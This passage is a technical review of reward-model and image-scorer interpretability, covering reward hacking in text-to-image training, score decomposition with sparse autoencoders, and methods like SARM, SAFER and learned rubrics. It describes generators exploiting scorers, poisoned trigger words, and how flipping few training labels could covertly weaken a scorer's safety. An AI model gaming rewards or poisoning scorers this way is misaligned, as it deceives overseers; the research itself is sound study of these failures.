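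The developer then calculates the corrected effect separately for each prompt. If these effects average 0.3 with a standard deviation $s$ of 1.5, the 95% confidence interval for the average over $n$ prompts is $0.3 \pm 1.96\,s/\sqrt{n}$. With 50 prompts the interval is −0.12 to 0.72, which includes zero, and with 200 it narrows to 0.09 to 0.51. About 200 prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size.

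Someone who tests 15 attributes at the 5% level has a 54% chance of at least one false alarm if none of the attributes has an effect and the tests are independent. Retesting the attributes that passed on new prompts removes most false alarms. Reward models use different scales, so a developer comparing two of them should also divide each effect by the spread of that model's ordinary scores.

### What image scorers miss

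Training an image generator on a scorer makes the scorer's biases visible. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro-1B, an open model that can generate images, with three scorers and tracked its images on eight measures. The first scorer, HPS, predicts which images people prefer. The second, Grounding DINO, detects whether the requested objects are present. The third, ORM, is a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

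Training on a scorer mostly improved the measures closest to its own. Training on HPS raised aesthetic scores and lowered the match to the prompt, while training on either of the others did roughly the reverse. The table's realism scores come from WISE, a benchmark that uses GPT-4o as its judge, where the untrained model scored 0.36. The last column adds ArtifactReward, a scorer the team designed.

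| Training scorer | Typical bias | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | Vivid, over-saturated colours | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | Simple scenes centred on objects | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| ORM | Simple scenes centred on objects | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | Colours still over-saturated | 0.48 | 0.58 |

In every setting, the images also contained structural artifacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why training did not remove them, the team collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible artifacts. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, close to chance. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and ORM did so in 149. When these two scorers gave different scores, they favored the clean image about three-quarters of the time.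 ImageReward, the best of the eight existing scorers, reached 68%, counting ties as half. Training a generator on such scorers therefore does little to discourage artifacts.

ArtifactReward scores an image by prompting Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, to answer whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so 0.6 for "no" and 0.2 for "yes" gives 0.75. The team used only about 200 labelled images to improve the question instead of retraining the model. An automatic procedure found images that the model misjudged with the current question, used a language model to revise the wording, and kept the versions that worked best. The final question mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate surrealism. ArtifactReward was right on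 80% of the pairs.

Adding ArtifactReward to training improved realism in every setting but made colour somewhat worse. When it was added to HPS, the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Each of the existing scorers also raised the 1-billion-parameter model's realism above its starting point. In the 7-billion-parameter version, however, HPS alone lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47, and adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.66.

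These gains rely on GPT-4o's judgement, and GPT-4o may miss some of what the scorers miss, so human ratings would be stronger evidence. ArtifactReward still gets one pair in five wrong, and a generator trained on it for longer could learn to exploit those errors.

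## Locating what sets the score inside a scorer

Editing an answer and scoring it again can show that a reward model favours agreement with the user, but not which part of the network produces that preference. Someone with the weights can look for that part, but most interpretability tools are built for models that output text and must first be adapted to models that output a score.

### From a vocabulary to one number

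The logit lens uses the matrix that turns a language model's last activation into token scores. Attribution uses the same matrix to measure how much a component favours one token over another. A reward model replaces this matrix with a single vector, the reward direction $w$, so these tools have no tokens to rank. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes an open-source library that uses $w$ wherever a language-model tool would use the matrix.

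The library starts from the formula for the score, $r = w^\top h + b$, where $h$ is the residual stream at the answer's last token. Because $h$ is the sum of the embedding $h_0$ and everything the layers added to it, the score is also a sum:

$$r = w^\top h_0 + \sum_{\ell}\big(w^\top a_\ell + w^\top m_\ell\big) + b$$

Here $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks at layer $\ell$. A model with 32 layers has 65 such terms plus the constant $b$. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on $h$ gives a second split, by feature:

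$$r \approx \sum_i z_i\,(w^\top d_i) + w^\top b_{\mathrm{dec}} + b$$

Each feature contributes its strength $z_i$ times its alignment $w^\top d_i$ to the score. A researcher can compute the alignment without running the model. This breakdown of the score is approximate because the SAE does not reconstruct $h$ perfectly.

Suppose $w = (1,1)$ and $b = 0$, and the SAE has an "accurate" feature with vector (1, 0) and an "agrees with the user" feature with vector (0.6, 0.8). Their alignments with $w$ are 1 and 1.4.

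| Answer | Strength of "accurate" | Strength of "agrees" | Last activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2 | 0 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| Agreeable | 1 | 1 | (1.6, 0.8) | 2.4 |

The more agreeable but less accurate answer scores higher. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the model predicts that a labeller would prefer it 60% of the time. Splitting the score into agreement and accuracy also shows where the fault is, since one unit of agreement adds as much to the score as 1.4 units of accuracy.

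Real reward models also normalise $h$ before applying $w$. Llama-based models divide $h$ by the root mean square of its entries, then multiply each entry by a fixed weight. With all those weights at 1, the two answers in the example score 1.41 and 1.90, so the gap grows from 0.4 to 0.48. The split stays exact if the researcher divides each answer's terms by the root mean square for that answer. Nadaf's library leaves this step out of its terms, so its split by component is also approximate.

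### When the preference appears

Nadaf tested the library on two open reward models, each with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. Skywork has one reward direction. ArmoRM scores 19 objectives, and a gating network weights them based on the prompt. The library uses an unweighted average of ArmoRM's 19 directions instead of the gate's weights, so its ArmoRM results apply to an approximation of the model's actual score.

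The tests used about 695 preference pairs from RewardBench. For each pair, the library projected the residual stream onto $w$ after every layer and recorded the layer at which the gap between the two answers' projections first reached half its final value. For example, if the gap is 0.1, 0.4, 2.2 and 4 after the last four layers, it reaches half its final value at the third of them. The table gives this depth as a fraction of the network, with the standard deviation across pairs.

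| Category | Depth, Skywork | Depth, ArmoRM | Final gap, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

On Skywork, the preference appeared at around layer 29 in every category. Nadaf attributes ArmoRM's earlier and more variable depths to its multiple objectives, but small final gaps may be a simpler explanation. The larger ArmoRM's final gap in a category, the later the preference appears, and when the final gap is tiny, a small fluctuation in an early layer is enough to reach half of it. Leaving out pairs with very small gaps would show how much of the difference between the models remains.

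The model may also have compared the answers earlier than a late depth suggests, because the projection only detects information that lies along $w$ at the last token. The same information may have been present much earlier in another direction, or at the word that made one answer worse.

### Why attribution and patching disagreed

In both models, attribution ranked the last MLP block among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for helpfulness, safety and correctness. To test whether the score depends on such blocks, Nadaf took preferred answers and replaced each block's activations, one block at a time, with those from the rejected answer. The test covered one pair per category. Each pair took about 30 minutes, so all 695 would have taken two weeks per model on the single GPU used.

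The table compares the ranking of the 64 blocks by attribution with their ranking by patching effect. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last MLP had the largest attribution, 5.6 points, but patching it barely changed the score. Patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.3 points, although its attribution was unremarkable. Nadaf's explanation is that other components can make up for a late block, as a backup component can in a language model, but not for an early one.

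Redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP, because only the normalisation and $w$ come after it, so no later component could compensate. Swapping its output at the last token should change the score by roughly the difference attributed to it.

A likelier cause is that the library copies activations position by position and stops at the end of the shorter text. If the preferred answer has 60 tokens and the rejected one has 50, the last ten positions keep their original activations. These include the only position $w$ is applied to, so swapping the last MLP changes nothing. The same swap in the first layer replaces the content of 50 tokens, so a large effect is unsurprising. Attribution covers only the last token, so the two rankings measure different things.

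*Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) provides evidence for this explanation from Themis and Prometheus, two language models that other teams had fine-tuned as judges. Vasava and Jiang had GPT-4o insert errors into news summaries, such as a wrong name or a wrong tense, and kept the pairs in which the error changed the judge's rating. They then restored activations from the clean summary at chosen positions.

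Restoring MLP outputs at the error mattered mainly in layers 0 to 5. At the last token, attention affected Themis most in layers 13 to 15, and MLP effects then grew until they peaked in the final layer. In Prometheus, the final MLP instead moved the score away from the clean rating. Early and late layers can therefore both matter in the same model, depending on which token the researcher patches.

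Vasava and Jiang also applied the logit lens to the tokens for ratings 1 to 5. Ratings emerged sharply at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. In Llama-3-8B, the model Themis was built from, ratings emerged at layer 28, so fine-tuning seems to have adjusted an existing process. Because the pairs include only errors that changed the rating, these results provide little evidence about errors that a judge misses.

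Attribution is still a poor substitute for an intervention, but Nadaf's correlations are weak evidence of redundancy in reward models. They come from a single-author preprint and only six combinations of pair and model. A fairer test would swap activations only at the last token and use many pairs.

### Adding a concept to the score

Nadaf also extracted directions for six concepts by taking the difference between average activations on contrasting examples. Nadaf then added each direction $v$ to the residual stream at strengths $\alpha$ from −2 to 2 and measured how much the score rose per unit of strength.

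| Concept | Cosine with $w$, Skywork | Slope, Skywork | Slope ÷ cosine, Skywork | Slope, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.0063 |

On Skywork the responses were almost perfectly straight lines, which Nadaf takes as a strong sign that the model represents these concepts linearly. However, the library adds the direction at the final layer by default, where a straight line follows almost directly from the formula for the score. If $v$ has length 1,

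$$\Delta r = w^\top(h + \alpha v) - w^\top h = \alpha\,\|w\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and $w$. The slope should then be the cosine times a constant, and the fourth column is indeed nearly constant. The slopes therefore add almost nothing to the cosines. Adding $v$ at an earlier layer would be a real test, because the later layers could then ignore or reverse the change.

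The cosines carry information, since a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.016 with $w$, and Skywork's are at least 15 times that. But adding either confidence or hedging raises the score, even though they are close to opposites. Their directions may share something else, such as a difference in length or fluency between the contrasting examples.

The results on agreement need the same caution. Adding the agreement direction raised Skywork's score, yet Skywork scored flattering agreement with a false claim lower than an honest correction. Nadaf suggests that the model rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery. The flattery test used only two pairs and gave a Cohen's d of −5.82. With so few pairs, d can be very large just because the pairs give similar results. For example, score changes of −1.0 and −1.2 give a d of about −7.8. The library's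 other bias tests used one to three pairs each, and Nadaf recommends at least 30.

### Features that move the score

Nadaf has not yet tried the split by SAE feature on a real reward model. An earlier forum post, *Interpreting preference models w sparse autoencoders*, looked for features that affect the score in a 7-billion-parameter reward model. It used SAEs at six layers, from layer 2 to layer 20, with about 32,000 features each. At those depths a feature also acts through later layers, so its alignment with $w$ would not measure its full effect. The post instead used gradients to shortlist 300 features, then removed them one at a time and rescored the answers. This took about 100 times less compute than removing every feature would have.

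One feature responded to "I don't know", and removing it raised the score of one answer from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features penalised web addresses, and a fake address scored below an unrelated fact about Paris. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score, as did telling users that they were right and the assistant was wrong. Removing three features that responded to such concessions reversed only part of the increase, so other features must also reward them.

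The study searched only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps, out of about 155,000. The author describes the reward model as poor at separating preferred from rejected answers, and its training data as inconsistent, so newer reward models may not have such crude preferences. One commenter asked whether the SAE was needed, since a developer could read high-scoring answers, guess what they share and test the guess by editing. The author replied that an edit may change several things at once, and that the SAE's features can show which ones. For example, removing a sentence to shorten an answer also removes its punctuation. The study doesn't compare the two approaches directly.

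Features can also help detect when a small change in wording has reversed a preference. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) paraphrased pairs of answers, added stock phrases to them or inserted a trigger word that the model had learned to respond to from poisoned training data. It then measured how much each feature's strength differed between the two answers, before and after the change. A feature that differs by 0.2 on the original pairs and 1.5 on the altered ones is unstable.

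A classifier using SAE features recognised the reversed pairs much better than one using raw activations. The stock phrases are a questionable test of wording alone, though, because one was a warning that a correct answer "may be harmful or misleading", which could reasonably affect the answer's score.

Recognising a property in the activations does not show that it affects the score, a point that *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes about SAE features in language models. *One Bias After Another* found that linear classifiers could separate examples by length, expressed uncertainty or answer position from a reward model's final-layer activations, with classification scores of up to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. In the earlier example with $w = (1,1)$, a property that lies along $(1,-1)$ would be just as easy to detect but would contribute nothing to the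 score. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) groups activations by qualities such as harmlessness and verbosity, and treats an answer's distance from a group as a sign of how much the model relies on that quality. Showing that the quality affects the score would also require a check against $w$ or an intervention.

### Good reasoning or a finished solution

A feature that separates high-reward answers from low-reward ones may track something other than the quality its label suggests. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) studied answers that a language model had produced during reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. They selected 1,000 high-reward answers as examples of good reasoning and 1,000 low-reward answers as examples of bad reasoning. They ran these answers through Llama-3.1-8B and trained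 an SAE with 16,384 features on the model's layer 22 activations. Because Llama is a text generator rather than a scorer, the results concern how to interpret reward labels, not a scorer's internals.

They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each answer's average distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. If these distances are 1 and 4, the score is (4 − 1)/4, or 0.75. A score near 0 means that the groups overlap. The score was 0.005 with all the features. It rose to 0.79 after they kept only the features that individually separated the groups and mapped the answers into a plane.

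Some of that increase was guaranteed because the team chose the features for separating these same answers, so it does not by itself show that they are reasoning features. The team also found that the good answers were more often finished. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the good answers and 69% of the bad ones, and all of the good answers closed their reasoning section, compared with 83% of the bad ones. The good answers were also much longer, with a median of 1,211 words against 453.

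Nagilla and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the text, without activations, to find out how much of the separation such cues could explain. In the table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Information used | Score |
|---|---|
| Words and phrases | 0.84 |
| Words and phrases, with digits and answer-format cues removed | 0.83 |
| Length, closed reasoning section and boxed answer | 0.70 |
| Length only | 0.60 |

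In an SAE that another team had trained on ordinary text, no feature passed the threshold for separating the groups, and the 50 features that differed most between the groups gave a silhouette of only 0.02. The silhouette of 0.79 therefore depended on training the SAE on these particular answers.

Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features largely reflect whether a solution is complete. The evidence that completeness plays a part is good, but "largely" is harder to support. The three structural cues scored 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the text classifier still reached 0.83 after the team removed the digits and answer-format cues. Its remaining success could come from the topic, the style or real differences in reasoning. The controls show that a reader doesn't need the SAE to tell the groups apart, but they don't measure how much of the difference comes from quality.

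Comparing only finished solutions of similar length to the same problems would help separate correctness from completeness. If a feature still distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones, completeness could not be the reason. Another test would be to cut off a correct solution before its final answer. A feature for completeness should then weaken, even though the remaining reasoning is unchanged. For a reward model, one could also remove the feature and see whether the score changes.

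### Scorers of single reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so a search procedure can drop weak solutions before they are finished. Few studies have examined the internals of these scorers, and Nadaf's library does not yet support attribution by step. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence, from two 7-billion-parameter scorers of mathematical reasoning. In one example, a step received a score of 0.973 even though it required $x$ to be at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible.

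The team trained an SAE for every layer of each scorer. They labelled the steps that were mathematically wrong but scored highly, and compared each feature's average strength on those steps with its average on all other steps. They kept features whose difference was more than four times its standard error. With about 32,000 features in a layer, about two per layer would pass this threshold by chance if none were related to the errors.

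A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the wrong steps all had high scores, while the other group mixed high-scoring correct steps with low-scoring ones. A feature could therefore pass because it is active whenever the score is high, even when the step deserves that score. Comparing wrong and correct steps with similar scores would avoid this.

To test the selected features, Song and colleagues set each one to a range of values, recomputed the score at each value and averaged the scores, weighting each by how common its value is. Suppose a feature is weak in 70% of steps and strong in 30%, and a step would score 0.50 with the weak value and 0.95 with the strong one. The step's adjusted score is 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.635, whichever value the feature started with.

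Changing the selected features lowered the scores of the high-scoring wrong steps by about 0.04 on average and left the scores of normal steps almost unchanged. Changing random features had little effect on either. This is good evidence that the selected features influence the scores, but most of the error remains. Using the adjusted scores to choose solutions raised average accuracy from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH (competition problems) and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K (school-level word problems).

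### Judges and image scorers

Language models used as judges have received more attention, perhaps because they output tokens and existing tools work on them. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) examines whether a judge that gives the wrong verdict lacks the information for the right one. On tests where the longer or more polished answer is the worse one, a judge can do worse than chance. A probe trained on the same judges' activations scored 0.846, so the activations contained much of the information needed for the right verdict, even though the judges' verdicts did not reflect it.

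*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a small set of components in the middle and late layers evaluates answers, and that a single direction causally affects the judgement. In most of the models tested, these components were fairly separate from the rest of the network, but in Gemma-3-12B they overlapped with the components for general knowledge. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) traces scoring bias to a direction in activation space and tests that direction's effect by changing it. A developer who finds such a direction in a judge still has to check whether it also represents legitimate reasons for a rating.

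There seems to be almost no comparable research on the internals of image-preference scorers, and most evidence is behavioural. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, found that HPSv2 agreed with human preferences 65.7% of the time on one dataset, while its accuracy on separate tests of visual understanding ranged from 49% to 92%. Such results show what a scorer misses, but not whether the network fails to detect an error or detects it and gives it no weight.

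The decomposition should also work for some of these scorers. HPSv2 and PickScore, another widely used scorer, convert the prompt into a vector $t$ and the image into a vector $v$, and base the score on $t^\top v$. The prompt vector takes the place of the reward direction, so each part of the image network contributes its projection onto $t$. Since $t$ changes with every prompt, a feature for vivid colours might raise the score on one prompt and lower it on another. A researcher could compute the feature's alignment with $t$ over thousands of prompts. If the alignment were positive on nearly all of them, including prompts that ask for muted colours, that would suggest the feature contributes to the preference for over-saturated images, which the researcher could test by removing it.

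## Building or repairing a scorer through readable features

A developer who finds a feature that distorts a score can then correct the scorer. To do this, some researchers build scorers from readable parts, while others use readable features to repair the training data of an ordinary scorer.

| Design | What a developer can read | What a developer can change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named objectives with a gate | A score and a weight for each objective | The weights | Ratings on every objective |
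| Linear head on sparse features | Each feature's contribution to the score | The weight of any feature | Training an SAE and labelling its features |
| Data selected by features | How strongly safety features separate the two answers in a training pair | The training pairs | An SAE, plus retraining the scorer after each change |
| Written rules | Each rule, its weight and its result | The wording and the weights | Many calls to a judge model for each output |

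### Named objectives

ArmoRM, released in 2024, adds up its scores for 19 objectives, such as helpfulness and verbosity, using the weights that its gate sets for each prompt:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k g_k(x)\,r_k(x,y)$$

Suppose there are only two objectives, helpfulness and safety. A detailed answer scores 4 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and a refusal scores 1 and 5. For a coding question, the gate might give helpfulness a weight of 0.9 and safety a weight of 0.1, so the detailed answer wins 3.7 to 1.4. For a dangerous request, the weights might be 0.2 and 0.8, so the refusal wins 4.2 to 1.6.

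A developer can see which objective decided each comparison. But Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* that the score for each objective is still opaque. A high helpfulness score doesn't show what in the answer earned it. The design also needs ratings on every objective, which cost more to collect than a choice between two answers.

### A score made of sparse features

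Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative, SARM, that needs only ordinary preference pairs. In the first of two stages, they train a TopK SAE on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using 50 million sequences of web text. They use only the last token of each sentence, to get features for the meaning of a passage instead of single words. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the SAE has 65,536 features, of which 192 can be active at once.

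In the second stage, they discard the layers above the SAE, freeze its encoder and attach a linear head. They then train the head and the layers below the SAE on about 80,000 preference pairs. The score is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\,z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ at the answer's last token. Unlike the split by feature in a finished reward model, this sum is exact, because only the features reach the head.

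The table gives results on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the RewardBench test. The "ties" category covers questions with several equally good answers.

| Scorer | Parameters | Overall | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM-4B | 4.3 billion | 73.6 | 91.3 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | not public | 72.3 | 87.3 | 85.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.5 billion | 71.8 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
| ArmoRM | 7.5 billion | 66.5 | 82.2 | 66.3 |
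| SARM-3B | 2.7 billion | 64.2 | 87.3 | 55.6 |

SARM-4B, which uses the lower half of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, had the highest overall score of the models compared. More than two-thirds of its lead over Skywork came from ties, and it did worse than Skywork on safety. Replacing the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the overall score to 68.4, so the pretrained features helped. Measuring how much readability lowers the score would also require an ordinary reward model built from the same half of Llama and trained on the same pairs, which the paper does not include.

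### Repair through the training data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, keep the usual scorer design and change its training data. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related comparisons, then trained an SAE on the reward models' activations. To find safety features, they compared each feature's total strength on the preferred answers, $h_i^+$, with its total on the rejected ones, $h_i^-$:

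$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

The constant $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all features, and it keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. For example, if $C$ is 300, a feature with totals of 900 and 300 has a score of 600/1,500, or 0.4. GPT-4o rated the most extreme features for relevance to safety on a scale from 1 to 5, and the team kept 32 features rated 5.

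They then scored every training pair. For each answer, they added the strengths of the features with positive $s_i$, subtracted those with negative $s_i$, and divided the total by the answer's length. The pair's score is the preferred answer's result minus the rejected answer's. To weaken the scorer, they reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and retrained it. To strengthen it, they removed the lowest-scoring pairs. The table gives the resulting RewardBench scores.

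| Change to the training data | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Reverse 0.5%, chosen by features | 83.1 | 89.1 | 86.9 | 90.8 |
| Reverse 5%, chosen by features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |
| Reverse 5%, chosen by reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Reverse 5% at random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Remove 4%, chosen by features | 94.2 | 90.8 | 96.5 | 90.9 |

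Reversing about 500 labels lowered the smaller model's safety score by nine points and barely changed its chat score. Choosing pairs by the size of the reward gap instead damaged both abilities, so the features isolated something specific to safety. An attacker could also use this method to weaken a scorer without affecting its score on a general chat test.

The evidence for repair is weaker. Removing 4% of the pairs raised the safety score by 1.9 points on the smaller model and 1.6 on the larger one. But reversing 0.5% of the labels at random, which should if anything do slight harm, raised the smaller model's score by 0.9, so differences of one or two points may be partly noise. The team tried removing five different percentages of the pairs, between 2% and 10%, and 4% gave the best safety score for both models.

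### Feature labels and side effects

A developer who changes a feature's weight relies on its label. In SARM, GPT-4o labelled one feature "ethical considerations", but the text that activated it included "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The feature may partly respond to polite closings, in which case increasing its weight would reward answers for ending politely.

A feature's label can also have the right topic but the wrong direction. The top-ranked feature in Shi and colleagues' search was more active in the preferred answers, yet GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harm. A developer who trusted that description might reduce the feature's weight and make the scorer less safe. The team compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of human raters on 500 random features, and they matched exactly for over 80%. But the ratings measured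 only how relevant a feature was to safety, not whether it stood for safe or unsafe behaviour.

In SARM's second stage, the encoder is frozen but the layers below it continue to change, so a direction's meaning can shift after SAE training. Zhang and colleagues avoid outdated labels by labeling the features after this stage. But evidence that the features were clean in the original Llama may not apply to the finished scorer.

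The effect of changing a weight is easy to calculate. Multiplying $w_i$ by $c$ changes an answer's score by

$$\Delta r = (c-1)\,w_i\,z_i$$

Changing a feature's weight doesn't affect the scores of answers in which the feature is inactive. There is no such guarantee with an ordinary reward model. But the feature may be active in more places than its label suggests. Suppose a refusal feature has a weight of 0.5. On a harmless question, a refusal activates it at strength 2 and scores 1, while a helpful answer scores 1.8. Doubling the weight raises the refusal's score to 2, above the helpful answer's.

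In one example from the SAFER data, a user asks for tips on performing a backstab in the video game *Dark Souls*. The preferred answer gives the tips, and the rejected one refuses on the grounds that the activity is not safe or positive. A larger reward for refusals could reverse this preference.

Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant. The scores of preferred answers to safety prompts clearly rose, while the distribution of all other answers' scores stayed largely the same. This supports the claim of selective control, but they show the result only as histograms, which could look the same even if many individual preferences reversed. A better test would count those reversals, especially on harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

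Shi and colleagues report a similar small test on an ordinary reward model. Multiplying the strength of one safety feature by 5 raised the scores of preferred answers by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 chat pairs.

### Scoring with written rules

Written rules avoid the problem of labelling features, since the developer can read what the scorer is supposed to check. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, learn a set of rules for rating images. A vision-language model answers whether an image satisfies each rule, and the score is the weighted sum of its probabilities of answering "yes":

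$$r(x,y) = \sum_j w_j\,P(\text{yes} \mid \text{rule}_j, x, y)$$

To find the rules, Gemini 3 Flash explains why people preferred one image in each pair and turns its explanations into general rules. Another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, checks both images in each pair against every rule. A logistic regression then finds the weights that best predict the human choices, with a penalty that pushes the weights of redundant rules to zero. The procedure keeps up to 20 rules with positive weights, finds pairs that they rank wrongly and prompts Gemini to identify what is missing. It repeats this for ten rounds.

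The regression uses only 256 preference pairs, although an existing reward model helped to select them. On MMRB2, a benchmark of image preferences, Qwen with the learned rules agreed with people 62.5% of the time, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3, a conventional image-preference model. Qwen scoring one image at a time without the rules reached 58.0%, counting ties as half. On HPSv3's own test data, however, HPSv3 scored 74.0% and the rules 63.9%. The rules also require 20 calls to the judge per image, and Kao and colleagues' estimates imply about 21 times the computation of a reward model built on a vision-language model.

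The rules make some faults obvious. In one set learned from HPSv3's data, the rule with the largest weight, 1.52, favors realistic and sophisticated lighting. Another, with a weight of 0.76, puts composition and atmosphere ahead of literal accuracy, including object counts. A rule against omitting requested objects to make a scene more attractive has a weight of only 0.02.

A developer can delete a bad rule, but the preference may remain because rules overlap. For example, several rules in the same set reward sharpness or technical quality. A clear rule also doesn't show why the network judging it answers "yes".

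### After training a generator

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues trained a generator on their scorers, so their results do not show whether a repair would still work as a generator learns to produce new answers that score well. A benchmark cannot test this because its answers are fixed. Doubling the weight of a safety feature also doubles the reward for activating it in some unintended way.

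For image scorers, evidence from such training comes from Kao and colleagues, who trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three different scorers and tested how well it followed short and long prompts. AutoRule, an earlier method that they adapted to images, also extracts written rules but gives them equal weights. The two rule-based scorers in this table learned from HPSv3's data.

| Training scorer | TIIF, short | TIIF, long | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
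|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| AutoRule | 69.1 | 67.2 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| AutoRubric-T2I | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |

Training on HPSv3 made the generator worse on UniGenBench++, while both sets of rules improved it. On three of the four tests, AutoRubric-T2I beat AutoRule by 0.7 points or less, so much of the benefit over HPSv3 seems to come from using written rules at all. Rules learned from PickScore's data beat AutoRule by 0.4 to 3.7 points.

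When 30 people chose among four images per prompt, they picked the AutoRubric-T2I image 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The test used only 20 prompts, so the result may not extend to other kinds of requests.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) combines rules with an opaque preference model. The preference model is either PickScore or the team's own model, trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare images. A faithfulness reward uses about 18 yes-or-no questions per prompt to check whether the image contains what the prompt requested. A constraint reward penalises unrequested additions, but only for prompts that a language model classifies as strict. This classification matched human judgement on 89.5% of 400 prompts.

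After a first round of training, the team inspected 205 failures and found two recurring exploits. The generator added garbled text, and it turned requested illustrations into photographs. They wrote a detector for each and used it as a veto on the preference reward $z_{\text{pref}}$:

$$\bar z_{\text{pref}} = z_{\text{pref}} - v\,\max(z_{\text{pref}},\,0)$$

Here $v$ is 1 if a detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise. An image with a preference reward of 1.5, a faithfulness reward of 0.2 and a constraint reward of −0.5 has a total reward of 1.2. If a detector finds garbled text, the preference reward falls to 0 and the total to −0.3. Passing the detectors adds no reward, so training doesn't push the generator to find new ways to satisfy them.

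The next table shows how often Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the trained generator's images to those of the original, FLUX.2.

| Reward used in training | With the Arena preference model | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| Constraint added for all prompts | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| Constraint added for strict prompts only | 64.2% | 58.1% |
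| Same, with detectors as vetoes | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Same, with detectors as a separate reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Average of the weights trained with and without vetoes | 66.0% | 62.6% |

The same readable check can help or hurt depending on how it enters the reward. When the detectors were a separate reward, they removed most or all of the earlier gains. As vetoes, they did not improve the overall result, though clean text accounted for 9% of wins instead of 3%. With the Arena preference model, clear losses to the original rose from 204 to 234 of 1,000 prompts. Only 92 prompts were losses both times, so the vetoes seem to have replaced some failures with others. Averaging the two sets of weights gave the best result. However, each figure comes from one random seed, and all but the average's come from the best of five checkpoints on the same prompts.

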